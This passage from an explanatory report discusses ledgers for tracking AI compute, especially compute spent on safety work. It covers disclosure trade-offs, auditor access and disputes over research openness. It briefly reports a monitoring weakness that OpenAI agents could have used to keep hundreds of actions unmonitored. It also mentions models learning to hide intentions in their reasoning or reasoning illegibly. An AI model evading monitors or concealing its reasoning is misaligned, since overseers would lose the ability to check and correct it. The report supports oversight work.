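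A small ledger could also avoid the most common fault in the table, which is issuing a receipt for an entry that is never added. Busy certificate logs often issue the receipt first and add the entry later, and they sometimes fail to add it. Ayer recommends that a log store the new signed root before it returns a receipt. A job ledger handling about 14 jobs an hour could do this without slowing anyone down.

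Someone has to check that the entries exist, because browsers generally don't. Firefox checks that the receipts have valid signatures, but not that the certificate is in the log. Keeler, the Mozilla engineer who announced Firefox's new rule, largely agreed with an earlier criticism that the design is complicated for the fairly weak guarantees it provides as deployed, but still considered it useful. A funder that collected receipts for jobs but never asked for an inclusion proof would, like Firefox, be trusting the log operator to have recorded them.

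Finally, certificate logs don't have to last very long, because certificates expire and operators close old logs and open new ones. Valsorda (2026) announced the planned closure of one such log in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* and kept an archive that anyone could download, but Ayer pointed out that Chrome still listed the log as usable. Job entries need to be kept longer because they don't expire. If a company makes a promise for 2027 to 2030, readers may want the first entries in 2031 or later, when the company might no longer want them available, so someone else should own the archive from the start.

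### Computing programmes for researchers

Certificate logs do not record why someone wanted a certificate. Public computing programmes have more applicants than they can serve, so they have to ask why people want chips.

*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) compares programmes in several countries. In the United States, researchers can apply to ACCESS, a National Science Foundation programme, for time on advanced computers. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot combines government clusters with cloud credits and other resources from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. The pilot has 26 corporate and nonprofit partners and provides about as much computing as 5,000 H100 chips, five times the number of chips in the running example.

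A job ledger would be harder to keep for a mixed system like the NAIRR, where some researchers use a government cluster whose scheduler records hours and others spend credits with a cloud company that bills in dollars. A credit of $100,000 buys 50,000 chip-hours at $2 each but only 25,000 at $4. The ledger would need the hours from each company's bills as well as the value of the credits. If it recorded only the value, a fall in prices would increase the amount of research without changing the record.

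When the US government was planning the NAIRR, Heim and Anderljung (2022) of the Centre for the Governance of AI warned against judging projects only by their intended use. They noted that an AI system for discovering drugs can also help someone design toxic substances, and that the uses of a general-purpose model are even harder to predict. Their *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* therefore recommended tiers of access, with more review for projects that receive more compute. They chose compute because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and because compute is easier to measure than the quality of a project's data.

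Tiers suit a job ledger well because machines record the quantity that triggers the review. For example, a pool could give projects under 5,000 chip-hours a brief review and require an outside reviewer for larger ones. The limit would apply to each project's total, not to single jobs. A project consisting only of job 48213 would get the brief review, while any project that included job 48502, at 6,144 chip-hours, would need the outside reviewer. Tiers don't establish purpose either, but they help reviewers focus their limited time on the projects that could do the most good or harm.

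Heim and Anderljung also wanted researchers to be able to spend their compute budgets on models that other organisations host. This matters for safety research, much of which consists of asking existing models questions. They estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, probably needed less than $100 of computing, and their rough calculation gives $24. By comparison, training Google's PaLM model cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million. Because the GPT-3 study ran on OpenAI's computers, a pool that paid for such a study would have no job to log, and its ledger would miss the study unless it also recorded outside purchases.

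The European Union's EuroHPC programme, which shares supercomputers across European countries, offers researchers free computing time. Companies can apply too, but only if they commit to publishing the results. This requirement doesn't prove that a project was safety work, but it gives specialists something to compare with the original application and makes the programme less attractive to a company that wants to develop a secret product on public machines.

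A publication rule is weaker evidence of how much compute a project used. A project that publishes a paper on refusals could have used 3,000 chip-hours for tests, or those 3,000 plus 30,000 for unrelated training that the paper doesn't mention. A ledger could help if every published result listed the job numbers behind it. Readers could then add up the jobs that led to no publication and ask about the largest ones. Some would be honest failures, which are common in research, so an unpublished job would give an auditor a reason to ask questions but would not by itself suggest misconduct.

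The table compares these records with the four questions about a job ledger.

| Question | Certificate logs | Public computing programmes | Lesson for a job ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity: has anyone changed the entries? | Hash trees and outside monitors expose changes, most of them accidental | Depends on the records of each cluster and cloud company | Log each entry with two outside organisations |
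| Completeness: is everything there? | Major browsers reject unlogged certificates, but some other software accepts them | Use is spread over many providers | Refuse to count unlogged jobs towards a promised minimum; a ban needs other checks |
| Accuracy: is the entry true? | A website's owner can recognise a certificate it never requested | Schedulers and bills show the amount of use, not the computation | Alert project leaders to jobs in their name, and replay a sample |
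| Purpose: what was it for? | The logs don't show this | Applications come before the work, and some results afterwards | Review plans in advance and link publications to job numbers |

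## What publication costs and who acts on the record

Many of the checks described so far would work better if the operator published more, such as exact chip types, research plans and the requests that managers refused. But rivals and thieves can read a public ledger too. Researchers have measured very little of the resulting harm, so the evidence about it is mostly expert judgement and argument.

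### What each field gives away

The entry for job 48213 contains no code, data or results. A patient reader could still learn something from almost every field, especially by comparing thousands of entries.

| Field | What an outsider might infer |
|---|---|
| Chips and running time | The size of a new model, and roughly when it will be ready |
| Gap between submission and start | How short of chips the company is |
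| Energy | How hard the company's chips work |
| Account | Who works on what, and at what hours |
| Fingerprint of the job script | Whether the team has run the script before, or is using a public program |
| Job name and project | Which ideas look promising, or which weakness worries the team |
| Software versions, if the ledger supports replay | Which known security faults the cluster may still have |

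Suppose a company reserves 800 chips for 20 days. That is 384,000 chip-hours, or about 5.5 × 10²³ operations at the rate used earlier. If a rival guesses that the company trains on 20 tokens per weight, it can apply the rule of six operations per weight per token and estimate from the public ledger, before the model is released, that the model has about 68 billion weights.

A ledger could also help a rival that does have spies, because an entry linking the account rob-07 to a promising project would show them whom to befriend. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts on how rivals might steal AI research methods. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give away information in casual conversation. Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough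 to leak through an overheard phone call.

The operator could replace account names with codes that change every month, but readers could then no longer follow one user's work over time.

### How much would leak

The AI Futures Project has published rough guesses of how much progress in AI algorithms would leak to outsiders under each of its arrangements. The table combines these guesses with an estimate, cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, that better algorithms have recently had the same effect as tripling a developer's compute every year. At that rate, three years of progress would have the same effect for the leading companies as multiplying their compute by 27. For a hidden project that gets a share *s* of that progress, the multiplier would be roughly 3³ˢ.

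| Arrangement | Share leaked | Hidden project's gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 9 times |
| Filtered transparency, with redacted reports | 47% | 5 times |
| Nobody may leave the site or communicate with anyone outside | 14% | 1.6 times |

The last column only illustrates the scale, because Plan A would also slow the progress itself. The project warns that its authors are not security experts, and it would like experts to make their own forecasts, including forecasts of how quickly methods would leak.

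If the guesses are about right, redacting the reports would prevent less than a third of the leaks, because researchers would still know the methods when they went home. Leaks would fall greatly only if researchers were confined to the site, which few would accept. Even total transparency wouldn't reveal everything, since some progress comes from large datasets that would stay hidden.

All three figures are for arrangements in which people see code and experiments. A ledger of chip-hours and fingerprints would leak far less than a database of code, so 67% is much too high an estimate for the ledger.

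### The dispute over openness

In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project named total research transparency, rather than secrecy between competing projects, as one of Plan A's founding principles. The AI Futures Project argues that openness would make dangerous shortcuts less rewarding. One such shortcut is building a model that reasons in a form people can't read. Many researchers think this would reduce safety, but each company has a reason to explore it in case a rival does. If all research were open, each company would know that no rival was secretly ahead, and it would have to share any advantage it found.

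Openness would also let far more people study the latest models. Today most people with the skills for safety research work outside the leading companies and can't see the newest evidence.

Critics replied that the project underestimates the advantage of being first. A company that has worked on a method for six months still has a lead on the day its rivals read about it. The critics also worry that people could use published methods to improve models whose weights are already public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this worry some support, writing that methods for improving a finished model often need few resources, so a small team could use them without training its own model.

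The other concern is hidden projects. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Plan A aims to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. A secret project with the published algorithms might build it sooner. The AI Futures Project's main defence is to restrict the development of powerful new algorithms, so that there is less to leak. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain substantially uncertain.

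Nobody can withdraw a method once it is public, so some critics prefer plans that governments can amend later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the choice between spreading such methods and controlling them "highly contested" and take no side.

An operator can commit to a detail in the ledger without revealing it by publishing only its fingerprint, which makes it easier to decide what to publish. If the early disclosures do little harm, the operator can reveal more of the record in later years. It can't take back what it has already revealed, so it makes sense to start with fingerprints for any field whose risks nobody understands yet.

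### Publishing less, or later

The simplest compromise is for the operator to publish the root of the hash tree every day but release the entries six months later. The delay protects the company only while its methods are ahead. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that relied entirely on methods published six months late would need about 1.7 times as much compute as the leader, or eight times as much with a two-year delay.

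When ledger entries are published after a delay, the public can't check whether a company is currently keeping its promise. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team about ten months after announcing it. By then, readers of a ledger with a six-month delay would have had only the first four months of entries, and with a one-year delay they would have had none.

An operator can hide more by publishing coarse categories. It might publish only monthly totals, such as 60,000 chip-hours of safety work, 90,000 of mixed work and 450,000 of everything else. Readers could calculate each category's share but couldn't look up job 48502 and dispute its label. The operator might instead publish one entry per job but give only a range for its size, such as 1,000 to 10,000 chip-hours. A hundred such jobs could total anything from 100,000 to a million chip-hours, which is too wide a range for the public to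 account for compute use.

The operator could instead publish a commitment to each entry and open the entries only to auditors. The public could confirm that the operator hadn't changed the record since publishing the commitments, but would have to trust the auditors about its contents.

Mathematics can recover one public check. A Pedersen commitment hides a number *x* by publishing *gˣhʳ*, where *g* and *h* are fixed public values and *r* is a random number that the operator keeps secret. Multiplying two of these commitments adds the hidden numbers:

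*gˣhʳ* × *gʸhˢ* = *gˣ⁺ʸhʳ⁺ˢ*

An operator could commit to each job's chip-hours in this way and reveal only the total chip-hours and the total of the random numbers. Anyone could then multiply the commitments and check that the jobs add up to, say, 600,000 chip-hours, without learning any job's size. The operator would also have to prove that no entry was negative, or it could use a false negative entry to cancel out a job. The public still couldn't check what the jobs were.

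Finally, the operator could disclose more about larger jobs. Suppose jobs under 1,000 chip-hours appear only as a monthly total, jobs up to 5,000 get a basic entry, and larger ones get a full description. Job 48213 used 3,072 chip-hours, so the public would see its chips and hours. Job 48502 used 6,144, so the public would also see its research plan. If the smallest jobs make up 15% of recorded use, the public can't check the labels on 90,000 of the 600,000 chip-hours. As with tiered reviews, the limits would have to apply to whole projects.

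Tiers protect small experiments, where many new methods start, but not the largest training runs, whose size and timing a company may most want to hide. A company would probably accept tiers only if publication were also delayed.

### What outside auditors can see and say

The METR staff member who wrote for Planned Obsolescence expected companies to give auditors access rather than publish records, and companies are now moving that way. The writer thinks auditors "can get really far", especially if they work inside the companies.

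A friend of the writer compared the questionnaire process to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. An auditor can use a questionnaire to ask whether a company tests its models for dangerous behaviour, but with a job ledger the auditor can also notice a large job that nobody thought to ask about.

Open records would also make vague rules easier to apply. Many companies say they try not to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because a model might learn to hide its intentions there. Nobody can define "too much" in a questionnaire in advance, but outsiders who could see the training, including researchers at rival companies, could point to a particular run and argue about whether the pressure was too much.

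Auditors' freedom to publish differed across three recent reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review later in 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in October, Anthropic gave the researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessors have.

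| Review | Could the company stop publication? | What could it remove? | Could the auditors mention removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March | No, but it could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information | Any of its non-public information | Yes, but METR did so only if it judged them highly relevant |
| OpenAI, July to August | The auditors agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
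| Anthropic, from October | No | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Yes, and they can say whether the removals were justified |

The Anthropic terms are the most generous of the three, but they may not produce a public account of compute. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic described information about its compute and training as commercially sensitive and gave this as a reason for relying on auditors. The reported categories for removal are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Chip-hours aren't among them, so METR might be able to publish a checked safety share, but nobody has yet tested this.

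OpenAI received a 61-page report from its review, but the public saw only a summary. The auditors had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the auditors had not verified the fixes. Readers of the summary therefore can't check how serious the weaknesses were or whether they were fixed.

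Auditors sometimes criticise the companies they depend on. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used confidential material from Anthropic and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low catastrophic risk. Removing material from a report can also be harmless. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said none of it had affected the conclusions.

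But METR also admits that its need for good relations with the four companies influenced the report on them. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which someone checking promises of safety compute would want.

Financial ties can create a stronger conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that auditors placed inside a company shouldn't have other significant business with it.

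Six auditors also can't read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says they would spend most of their time keeping up. His firm sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but the objection is reasonable. A ledger would partly address it by letting auditors check a random sample. With 300 entries a month, each auditor would check 50, or two or three per working day. That seems manageable for checking whether a job matches its description, though judging the purpose of a disputed project could take days.

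### Who decides what happens next

A reader who finds a false entry needs somebody with the power to act on it. A reviewer of *AI 2040* argued that Plan A is only half a deal for this reason. The plan describes in detail how the United States and China would see each other's use of compute, and how each could destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed, but it contains almost nothing on how the two governments would settle a disagreement short of that.

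The reviewer's example is the fictional Chinese advance in continual learning. American regulators want to ban the research, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The reviewer objected that international agreements normally provide procedures so that the outcome doesn't depend entirely on power, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes.

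A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still preferred its choice. The project would welcome a better procedure, and it considers open research with case-by-case bargaining a significant improvement over the current situation. The reviewer answered that the lack of procedures would make governments reluctant to sign. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas in AI the warning would come from experts who often disagree.

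The reviewer seems right about this, and the difficulty applies to job ledgers too. An auditor can count missing chip-hours, but whether job 48502 was safety work is a matter for experts who may disagree. A promise about one company's chips is much simpler than a treaty, though, so the funder and the company could agree on a procedure before the first entry:

1. An auditor questions job 48502 and publishes the question.
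2. The company has 14 days to supply the research plan and explain where the trained weights went.
3. Three outside reviewers decide whether the job counts towards the promise.
4. If they can't reach a decision within a month, its 6,144 chip-hours don't count.

The last step matters most because, without a default, a company could keep every awkward job in dispute until the quarter was over and people had lost interest.

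A procedure still depends on people who are willing to use it. Another criticism of Plan A is that officials can explain away inconvenient evidence. The AI Futures Project's own list of possible failures includes regulators who are too deferential to companies and decision-makers who approve dangerous work because they underestimate the risk. In the earlier accounting example, a regulator on good terms with the operator could attribute the 33,600 unexplained chip-hours to faulty meters and take no action.

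The project's closest answer is that the public and the courts could see the same evidence as the regulator and judge whether it was acting reasonably. This supports publishing at least the totals, because a regulator can ignore a confidential report without anyone noticing. Deciding the response in advance also helps. A published rule could require an inspection whenever unexplained use exceeds 2% of capacity, which is 14,400 chip-hours in the running example. An official could still refuse to send inspectors, but would have to break the rule to do so.

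### What a published percentage does to the labels

Publishing a company's safety share may change what the company calls safety work. No study appears to have measured this effect for AI compute, so what follows is inferred from the incentives.

Suppose a company has promised that 15% of its 600,000 recorded chip-hours will go to safety, and has reached 60,000, or 10%. It could run another 30,000 chip-hours of safety experiments, which would cost $60,000 at $2 per chip-hour and delay other work. Or it could relabel five mixed jobs the size of job 48502 as safety, which would add 30,720 chip-hours and raise the share to 15.1%. The new label would not be an obvious lie, since training on human feedback does make models safer in some ways.

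The pressure would also affect individual researchers. If managers approve safety jobs more readily, a team that wants chips will describe its work as safety research. If outside critics watch the safety label closely, a cautious team might avoid useful research that also improves capabilities.

Publication might lead companies to leave some safety research off the ledger, or not to do it at all. The AI Futures Project lists this as a drawback of its own plan, because tests that reveal bad behaviour can embarrass a company, and open research would stop it from hiding the results. A company might then prefer safety projects that look good in public. A ledger that delayed publishing the results but not the chip-hours would reduce that temptation while still giving the company credit for the work.

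Fixed written definitions and a separate total for mixed work would help limit relabelling. An auditor could also test for it by taking jobs from before and after the company started publishing its safety share, removing the dates and the company's labels, and asking outside reviewers to classify them all. If the company's figures showed the safety share rising from 6% to 12%, while the reviewers' figures rose only from 6% to 7%, most of the reported increase would probably come from new labels rather than new research.

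The test needs entries from before publication began, so a company would have to commit to its old job records before anyone set a target. The reviewers would also need the research plans, since teams choose their own job names.
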